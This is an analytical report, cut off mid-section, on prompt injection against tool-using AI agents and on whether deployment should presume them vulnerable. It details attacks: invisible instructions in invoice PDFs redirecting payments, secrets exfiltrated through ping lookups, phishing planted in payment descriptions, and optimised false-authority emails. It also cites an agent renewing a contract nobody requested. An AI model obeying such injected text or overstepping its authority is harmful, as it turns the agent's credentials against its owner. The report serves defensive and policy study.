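# Presumption of vulnerability as a default for deploying tool-using AI agents

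## What is a presumption of vulnerability, and which agents would it cover?

A presumption of vulnerability is a rule that treats an AI agent as insecure until whoever wants to deploy it provides adequate evidence that it is secure. The rule would cover agents that read content strangers can write, act through software tools, and hold passwords or keys that let them act on someone's behalf. An attacker can turn such an agent against its owner by hiding instructions in the content it reads. Whether procurement rules, regulation or industry standards should adopt the presumption depends on how serious this weakness is, what evidence could show that a given agent no longer has it, and how much producing that evidence would cost.

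The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so surrounding software, called the harness, gives it a list of tools. The model requests a tool by writing out its name and the details of the request. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input text, and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task is done. Anything the agent learns about the world during the task therefore reaches the model as text.

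### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an agent for accounts payable, the checking and paying of suppliers' bills. When an invoice arrives in a mailbox the agent monitors, the agent looks up the matching order in the accounting system. It schedules a payment if the amounts agree and writes back to the supplier if they differ. The agent needs tools to read mail, search orders, send mail and schedule payments. It also needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys, tokens or logged-in sessions that let it act with someone's authority. Here, these are a token for the mailbox and a login to the accounting system with permission to create payments.

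Similar products are already on sale. Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, offers a service that reads an accounts-payable inbox, drafts replies to suppliers and turns invoices into bills. It also pays eligible invoices on the due date by entering a virtual card in the supplier's web portal. Customers can set the inbox feature, which is in beta, to read email from anyone, but bills still go through any approvers the customer has configured. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a more cautious design, in which the agent prepares draft invoices and a person approves them.

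An agent's credentials can permit actions that the company does not want, even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates this with an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover the case. The agent, however, may infer that renewal serves the task and go ahead.

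Attackers reach an agent through untrusted input, which is any content the agent reads that someone other than its owner or user could have written. For the accounts-payable agent, this includes nearly the whole mailbox, even mail from an honest, long-standing supplier, because a thief may have taken over the supplier's account.

### How an email can redirect a payment

Suppose the attacker sends an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. In the attached PDF, the attacker has added a few lines in white type on a white background. They claim that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has approved the change, and they instruct the reader to schedule payment of all open invoices to the new account today.

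The harness fetches the email, extracts the PDF's text, including the invisible lines, and places it after the company's own instructions. If the model treats the invisible lines as part of its task, it writes a request to the payment tool. The harness passes the request on with the company's valid login, so the accounting system accepts it without the attacker having to steal a password or break into a server.

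This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in text a model reads so that the model serves the attacker. It is indirect when the text comes from content such as a web page or an email rather than from the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, shortly after chatbots had gained access to the web. They found that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar, and they listed email to an automated assistant as another route. They compared feeding retrieved text to a model to running arbitrary code.

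Simon Willison, the developer and writer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains the cause in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them.

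Similar attacks have worked on real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses eleven of them. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a settings file on the developer's machine. Many commands that could send data out needed the developer's approval, but `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable, did not. `ping` looks up a computer's name before contacting it, so the agent put the secrets into the name, and the lookup carried them to the attacker's server.

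Security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates other people's code, permission to write in the compiler's directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

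Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them. The accounts-payable agent closely fits this description, because a supplier can ask for money but has no authority to release it, while the agent has that authority and reads the supplier's request and the company's orders as a single text. The agent's position is worse than the compiler's in one respect. Text in an email can change which action the agent takes, whereas the compiler's code fixed what it would do and the user could only supply a file name.

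### Which agents count as covered

The presumption would cover agents that combine untrusted input, tool access and credentials. An attack depends on each of these. If the agent reads only text written by the deployer's own staff, an outsider has nowhere to put malicious instructions. Without tools, a hijacked model can do little more than produce misleading text. If it has tools but no credentials, it can reach only what any stranger could. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that does little inside a tightly isolated agent could leak data or alter systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

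Two better-known tests cover different sets of agents. One is Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, which is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can fetch its owner's secrets and send them to an attacker. The test is easy to remember and explains many incidents, but it covers only data theft. An injection could make the accounts-payable agent pay the wrong account without leaking any data.

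Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it. Its three properties are the ability to process untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. "Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record or a payment schedule. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. If the job needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously, and at a minimum a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

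Willison welcomed the addition of state changes, but in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) he objected that the rule's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe". He argued that this combination can cause harm even when the agent has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters, so an agent without it could change things only in a place such as an isolated test environment. Meta nonetheless changed the label to "lower risk".

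For most powerful agents the tests agree. The cases where they part show what each one is really measuring.

| Agent | Covered agent? | Lethal trifecta? | All three Rule of Two properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts-payable agent above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's Payables Agent | Yes | No, on its described workflow | No, while a person approves its work |
| A bank's customer assistant | Yes, if looking up records counts as using a tool | No, unless links count as communication | No |
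| Claude's chat with web access, July 2026 | No, on a strict reading of "credentials" | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's agent reads PDFs that arrive by email, so outsiders write its input. It has its own user identity with permissions in the accounting system. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes it moving through that system's pages and entering data much as an employee would. This is tool use, so the agent is covered. But nothing in the described workflow sends information outside the company, and people must approve the consequential steps. For example, a new supplier record stays blocked until someone unblocks it. Under Meta's rule, human confirmation can remove the third property, so the agent passes.

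The bank's assistant answered customers' questions about their accounts. Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, found that an attacker could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a phishing message as a request from the bank to log in again. The attack did not require the assistant to be able to move money or contact the attacker, because the assistant could deceive the customer instead. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not address misinformation in an agent's response, which it counts among the lower-consequence outcomes. A convincing request for a banking login, inside the bank's own app, seems hard to count as lower-consequence.

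The definition of a covered agent falls short in the Claude case. Anthropic's chat assistant kept memories of earlier conversations and could fetch web pages, but only from addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared as links in pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) recounts that Ayush Paul built a site that told the assistant to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The sequence of pages it requested spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links inside fetched pages. The assistant used none of the user's passwords or keys, because the memories were already in its context. To cover such agents, a rule would have to count private data in the model's context as well as credentials.

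That is a real gap, but the covered-agent test's wider reach in the other two cases has an advantage, because external communication is hard to check for. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to its own user's inbox, which looks internal, but those messages could contain images hosted elsewhere. Willison describes how opening a message could pass data to an attacker's server. It is easier to establish from an agent's configuration whether it has tools and credentials.

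Human approval is also a poor criterion for a definition, because its value depends on whether the human is paying attention. In an Anthropic study published in August 2026 and reported by Willison, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and the vendor running the study replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated checks, and approving an invoice differs from approving a line of code, but the figure is low enough to matter. The presumption would still cover Microsoft's agent, and Microsoft or its customer would present the approval step as part of the evidence. Someone could then ask how often the approvers catch a bad invoice.

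The wide test covers many useful agents, including some that are well protected. That breadth is tolerable only if good evidence can lift the presumption.

### What a presumption does

A presumption determines what happens when evidence is missing or inconclusive. Criminal courts presume innocence, so the prosecution bears the burden of proof, meaning that it has to provide evidence of guilt and loses if that evidence is not good enough. Under a presumption of vulnerability, a company that wants to use an accounts-payable agent, or its supplier, has to show why the agent should be trusted with payments, and an unclear answer counts against deployment. Without the presumption, the company can run the agent until somebody demonstrates a problem, which in practice means that a sceptical security team or an outside researcher has to build a working attack.

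The presumption of vulnerability is rebuttable, meaning that evidence can overturn it. Most legal presumptions are rebuttable, but a few are conclusive, such as the presumption in English law that a child under ten cannot commit a crime. A rebuttal is evidence good enough to lift the presumption of vulnerability for a stated agent, configuration and use. For example, Anthropic has reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's automatic mode. That result could support a rebuttal for that product with those settings, but it would provide little evidence about an accounts-payable agent with other tools and other attackers.

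The amount of evidence needed to lift the presumption is a separate choice, and it probably determines whether the rule has any effect. According to a version of Microsoft's documentation, the company tested its Payables Agent for safety on 240 cases, in categories that included prompt injection as well as violent and sexual content. That might be enough under a weak standard. It would not be enough for Willison, who holds that in application security even 99% "is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. A rule that accepts any vendor's test report would add paperwork and little security, while one that requires proof that no injection can ever succeed would amount to a ban.

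Evidence about a particular agent can lift a presumption of vulnerability, but not an actual ban, which lasts until the lawmaker changes the rule. A presumption also differs from a finding that an agent is insecure, because it doesn't require a working attack. Blue41 had such a finding about the bank's assistant, supported by a working attack, and the finding lapsed once the bank had fixed the flaw and checked the fix with Blue41. A presumption would have applied to the assistant before Blue41 examined it, and could apply again if the bank later gave the assistant power to move money.

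People also confuse the presumption with "secure by default", which concerns the settings a product ships with. For example, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT uses fixed rules outside the model to limit the network requests that an injection could use to send data out, but OpenAI offers it as an option for people at elevated risk. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker. If OpenAI had switched the mode on for everyone, the product would have been more secure by default, but nobody would have had to prove anything to a buyer or a regulator. A vendor could also satisfy a presumption with evidence about a configuration that the customer has to set up by hand.

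### Three strengths of the presumption

Under the mildest version, the company may deploy the accounts-payable agent, but its engineers must plan as though an attacker already controlled the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this position. It treats the model as untrusted and puts enforcement in the software around it, so that the security argument holds whichever model the agent uses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a computer user who may fall for a phishing email, and the operating system has to stay secure even if that happens. OpenAI's guide offers designers a useful measure, the most consequential outcome an agent can complete before some independent decision intervenes. For the accounts-payable agent, that might be paying every open invoice to a thief. If the payment system refuses any bank account that a person has not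 confirmed, the worst outcome might be a batch of confusing emails.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) has the wording closest to a rebuttable presumption, but it concerns a related problem, software written by agents. It recommends treating this software as potentially compromised "until independent evidence establishes otherwise". The paper then calls for isolation, staged release, monitoring and rollback, which all belong to the assume-compromise version, and does not propose keeping the software out of use.

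A stronger version withholds privileges until evidence supports granting them. The accounts-payable agent could read invoices and draft payments from the first day, but a person would release the money. If testing and design evidence held up, the company might let the agent pay known suppliers on its own up to some limit, and raise the limit later. Meta's rule works roughly this way. It restricts what an unsupervised agent may combine until reliable defences exist, though it ties the change to general research progress rather than proof about a single product. OpenAI applied a similar idea to its Atlas browser with a "logged out mode", in which the agent browses and acts without the user's credentials. The Frontier Model Forum notes that narrowing an agent's scope may make it less usable. If the accounts-payable agent cannot release payments, for example, staff still have to do that part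 of the job.

Under the strongest version of the presumption, the company does not deploy the agent until the evidence is in, and people keep processing the invoices. Few writers on agent security go this far. Willison comes closest when he tells people who connect tools from different sources that the only way to stay safe is to avoid the trifecta entirely. But his advice is aimed at the combination of all three properties, so an agent that lacks one of them may still run.

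The versions also differ in the institutions they need. A company can assume compromise as an engineering practice without showing its reasoning to outsiders. Withholding privileges or refusing deployment requires someone to decide when the evidence is good enough, and a vendor judging its own product has an interest in deciding that it is.

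## Can a language model be made to ignore hostile instructions?

How hard the presumption should be to rebut depends partly on whether developers can fix the weakness inside the model. If a model could reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's, a vendor could rebut the presumption by switching to that model. Programmers have fixed a similar weakness in databases, and many security engineers expect developers to fix prompt injection too.

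### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is a language for querying databases. A website that looks up suppliers by name might build each query by pasting the visitor's text into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change what the query does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Programmers have known about this attack, called SQL injection, since the 1990s. They can prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database never interprets that text as a command, even if it contains SQL.

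In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting prompt injection to be cured in the same way as SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, argued that a language model does not separate instructions from data. It computes a likely next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that computation marks some text as commands and the rest as material to work on. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, label untrusted text, or scan for attacks, but all of these impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully prevented.

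The post also uses the older idea of the confused deputy. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Tymshare's compiler, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". A company should therefore judge the impact of an attack as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the accounts-payable agent, that means asking what a thief could do if logged in to the payment system as the agent. If the company cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its precautions, the job may not suit a language model.

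David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Suppliers cannot schedule payments, so an agent that has just read a supplier's email could not schedule one either. That would be safe, but it would prevent the accounts-payable agent from running fully automatically.

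The NCSC bases its argument on how models work and does not prove that a complete fix is impossible. It uses cautious phrases, "very possible" and "a good chance". OpenAI reached a similar view the same month, saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The admission is notable because the company had just launched a browser with an agent in it.

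### Can developers build the boundary in?

Models receive some information about where text comes from, because developers wrap each part of the input in tags that mark it as the user's message, a tool's output and so on. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models represent these tags internally. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify a text's tag from the model's internal activity, using identical passages in different tags so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When a text's style didn't match its tag, the probes mostly classified it by the role it sounded like. An attacker can exploit this by choosing the style of the text, even though the developer controls the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where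 it was highest.

Some researchers have tried to prove that no such boundary can be perfect. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) considers an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how distinct the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap means some error. Overlap is certain at the model's input, because a word such as "pay" has the same representation whoever wrote it, but the proof assumes it for the deeper layers, where context has changed the representations.

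This rules out a guarantee but does not set a minimum error rate. If TV were 0.998, the observer would be wrong only once in a thousand guesses. The proof also does not cover systems in which something outside the model authorises the use of tools, or models that process trusted and untrusted text separately.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit, which applies to filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No such filter can give similar rewrites to similar prompts, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every output safe. In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if the score is below some threshold. Safe prompts can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, and the filter must leave them all unchanged. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly at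 the threshold, which is unsafe. A computer has checked the proof, but the result is narrow. It doesn't cover a filter that simply rejects a suspicious invoice, better training, checks on the model's output, or human review.

Newer work suggests that developers can build at least part of the boundary. Models draw on earlier text through components called attention heads. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that gives each head a learned setting that can reduce its attention to text the surrounding software has labelled untrusted. To test it, they trained a second language model to write injections against a chosen target. The best resulting attacker succeeded on 97% of test goals against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Its success rate was 85% when that model had SecAlign, a defence that trains models to ignore injected instructions, and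 10% when it had the new defence. On a larger Meta model, Llama-3.3-70B, the new defence reduced the best attacker's success rate from 99% to 1%.

The 10% figure may be too low, because the attacker trained directly against the new defence succeeded so rarely that it had little to learn from. Attackers with full access to the model's internals could still reach a 50% success rate, using about three times as much computation. Even so, David C's claim that models enforce no boundary seems truer of the products on sale in 2025 than of all possible models.

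Shilov and colleagues designed their defence for cases where outside content is only data, such as a web page to summarise. But an accounts-payable agent has to act on what suppliers tell it, and perfectly separating instructions from data would not reveal which suppliers are lying.

### When a false claim looks like a true one

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases its argument on this problem. In one example, someone emails a request for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the department head really did, and the email contains no hidden command to strip out. An agent that disregards all such statements will also turn away people with genuine approvals.

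Their framework is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. A doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each norm, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply them to an agent's actions as well as to disclosures. The table shows how they apply to the forged invoice with instructions for the accounts-payable agent to send payment to a new bank account.

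| Parameter | Question for an agent | The forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | A thief posing as the supplier |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action? | The holder of the new account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company and the real supplier |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | New bank details and payment of open invoices |
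| Transmission principle | On what authority may it happen? | A claimed approval by the finance department |

An attacker can lie about any of these parameters to make an improper action look proper. Even when the agent has the parameters right, an attacker can influence its judgement of what is legitimate, for example by claiming that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting. Without independent evidence, the agent cannot tell these claims from honest ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude, informally, that any fixed rule must either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

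An appendix makes part of this precise. If an agent observes exactly the same things in two situations, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both, whatever policy it follows. When paying is right in one situation and serves an attacker in the other, the agent carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An agent that accepts only 5% of such requests will block 95% of the genuine ones, and a more intelligent model would do no better, because the information it needs is missing.

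The mathematics is simple, but there is disagreement about how often such pairs of situations occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but do not claim that every deployment has them. A trusted check that gives different results in the two situations removes the problem. For example, calling the supplier on a number already on file distinguishes a forged invoice from an honest one.

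### How the claim fared in experiments

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran their experiments on an email assistant that could read its user's mail and send messages. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails, identical within each pair except for one clause. One email claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while the other made a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine.

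They first tested whether two of Meta's injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random authority-claiming email as more suspicious than a random neutral one, and guessing gives 0.5. The result shows that these two products miss this kind of attack, but they were given only the email. A detector that also had access to the user's instructions might catch it.

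Training a model against injection with SecAlign did not help. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority, and its SecAlign version replied to 88.2%. The models replied to neutral emails almost as often, at 49.8% and 85.1%, so most of the failure came from ignoring the user's limits and only a little from the false claim.

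In an attack experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, write emails intended to make an assistant running on the same model send a message that its user had not authorised. The attacking model was given the assistant's standing instructions and could revise its email after feedback from a third model acting as judge. It had three independent runs of up to 15 emails in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original, unrevised emails. Its first email alone worked in 61.4% of cases. Most of the successful emails relied on a false claim that the user had already agreed. The researchers then sent the best emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other companies' models, and the success rate was 63.3% on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

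These conditions favoured the attacker. The assistant had instructions to act directly without asking the user, and it had no way to check a claim. A company could change both. It could also have the agent accept approvals only through the user's own channel, though the agent would then ignore genuine approvals that arrive by email. Most finance departments would probably accept that drawback for a change of bank details. The experiment is good evidence that a persistent attacker can defeat a model's judgement when there are no other safeguards, but it does not show how often a payment system with its own checks would lose money.

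Clear instructions also made a large difference when nobody was attacking. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked for both an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of them, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never sent it, and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12%.

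False claims do not work in every setting. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. This is probably because a reviewer can check the code itself, whereas an email assistant cannot check a claim about a conversation it never saw.

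### Human clerks fall for false claims too

People face the same trade-off as language models between accepting attacks and blocking honest requests. A clerk who receives a forged invoice, for example, may have only the email to judge it by. Criminals exploit this in business email compromise, posing by email as a supplier or a manager. Reported losses from this fraud were $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints.

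Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* that training people to resist phishing offered limited value. They sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. According to *Research*, SC Media UK's news report on the trial, 56% of the employees clicked at least one malicious link.

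It is less clear whether agents are easier to fool than people. Two benchmarks compared them on dark patterns, web designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), the designs worked on people in 31% to 33% of tasks and on agents in more than 70%. In *SusBench* (2025), people avoided the designs 67.5% of the time and the best agent 68.3%, with the other agents close behind. People did about equally well in both studies, so the two disagree about agents. Neither study tested prompt injection.

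One advantage people have over models is that they stop to ask when unsure. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, calls current models "far more gullible than people" and notes that an unsure restaurant worker would ask the boss, whereas a model just decides. The essay attributes this partly to training and engineering choices, which developers could change. But asking helps only if the agent has someone reliable to ask. In a test in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents refused a request in a suspicious email and were confident that they had done well. Neither had seriously considered that the request might be genuine, and both could check identities only through the same platforms an attacker might have taken over.

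Attacks on a model can also spread more easily than attacks on people. A con artist has to fool each clerk separately, but an email that fools one copy of a model may work at every company that uses that model, and the attacker can rehearse in private. The emails that worked on Claude and also worked on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that even using a mixture of models would offer limited protection. A company therefore has reason to tolerate a lower error rate from an agent than from its clerks.

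Organisations already assume that their staff will sometimes believe a lie. The Utah Division of Risk Management advises confirming any change in payment details by telephone and suggests having a supervisor confirm payments above a set amount. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, comparing them to customer-service staff. Some customers will mislead those staff, so the company uses software to cap the refunds they can give. OpenAI adds that detecting a well-made injection is as hard as detecting a lie, and that a filter often lacks the context it needs to do so.

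### How strong a presumption this supports

A given agent may rarely fail even though there is no general cure. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier calls prevention impossible "in the general case" but says that blocking in specific cases is getting much better. He cites a benchmark on which attackers beat Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

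The trade-off is more severe for some jobs than others. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a year and 50 of them give new bank details. If the agent passes those 50 to a clerk who phones the suppliers, it never has to judge whether a change of account is real, and it can still process the other 9,950. The trade-off is worse for an assistant that manages an executive's inbox, because many of its tasks depend on someone's claim that something is agreed, urgent or permitted. Checking each claim would remove much of the reason for having the assistant.

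The argument from principle gives good support to the mildest presumption, under which engineers plan as though an attacker already controlled the model, because nobody can currently guarantee that a covered agent is free of such control. The argument also supports withholding privileges for actions that could do serious harm and that depend on claims the system cannot check. Releasing money to a new account is such an action, but drafting a reply for a person to read is not.

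This argument does not justify keeping all covered agents out of use. It is about what the model can know and enforce, but a deployed agent also includes software and people that can check a claim or refuse a payment. How much protection they provide is a separate question. The exception, from David C, is that a company should not give the job to a language model if it cannot reduce the remaining risk to a level it can bear.

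A vendor's assurance that its model recognises injections should not be enough alone to rebut the presumption of vulnerability, even if the model does recognise hidden commands. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes 320 tasks based partly on documented frauds. Adding prompt injection to the frauds changed some models' vulnerability much more than others', which suggests that resisting a con and resisting a technical attack are separate abilities. A buyer would need evidence about both, and for the accounts-payable agent would also want to know who telephones the supplier.

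## How often do attacks on current agents succeed?

Attacks on the most resistant current models rarely succeed in standard tests, but a strong attacker can still succeed against some of them most of the time. Single attempts against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time in one test and 91% in another.

Most published figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers report a new model's abilities and safety tests. These figures quickly go out of date. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and released the model's successor ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

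### What the percentages count

Testers build scenarios, each with a task for the agent and a harmful action that the attacker wants, and make many attempts on each. They can report the share of all attempts that succeed or the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two results can look very different. In a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts on each, 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the scenarios.

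A third measure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports this measure for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

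If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 4.7%, that comes to 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figure for a hundred attempts is much lower, at 63%, because successes cluster in certain scenarios. In one of Opus 5's tests, for example, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. An agent can therefore do well on average and still do badly on one task.

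Testers also separate results by surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. In coding tests, the agent edits files and runs commands. In tool-use tests, it calls functions such as "send email". In computer-use tests, it looks at a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard, and in browser tests, it works only in web pages. An accounts-payable agent that calls the accounting system's functions directly belongs with tool use. Microsoft's Payables Agent works through that system's pages, so it is closer to computer use.

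### A benchmark that covers several developers

The most useful comparison between companies' models comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

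Gray Swan has since run further competitions and turned the best attacks into a benchmark, removing duplicates and keeping attacks that worked on several models. The scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as stolen data, deleted files or unintended payments. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, Gray Swan had added newer attacks, and Anthropic used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in the card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

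The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use.

| Model | Developer | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |
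| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Attack success rates differ widely between developers. In July, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than attackers achieved on Opus 5 when given 15 attempts. OpenAI then narrowed the gap considerably with Astra. A company that chose its invoice agent's model by price or general ability could end up with one several times easier to attack than the best available.

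Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse on the September version. Between the two tests, Anthropic changed one condition for Opus 5 that involved handing some requests to an older model, but found that this made little difference to other models on this benchmark. Contestants had probably found better attacks. If so, an agent can become easier to attack even if its developer changes nothing.

Models that took part in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because contestants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic left them out of its September comparison. Anthropic tested its own models without their added defences against injection, but tested other companies' models as publicly available, possibly with defences on. OpenAI states that Astra had its safeguards on. These choices probably do not explain Claude's lead, since extra safeguards would help the other models.

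The average also combines surfaces with different success rates. Given up to 15 attempts on Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. This suggests that the accounts-payable agent may be safer if the model calls functions directly than if it operates the accounting system's screens, although the scenarios on each surface also differ in other ways.

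### Why security researchers distrusted low figures

All of these attacks existed before Gray Swan ran them on the newest models. That makes the benchmark fair and repeatable, but a real attacker can study a defence and design a new attack against it.

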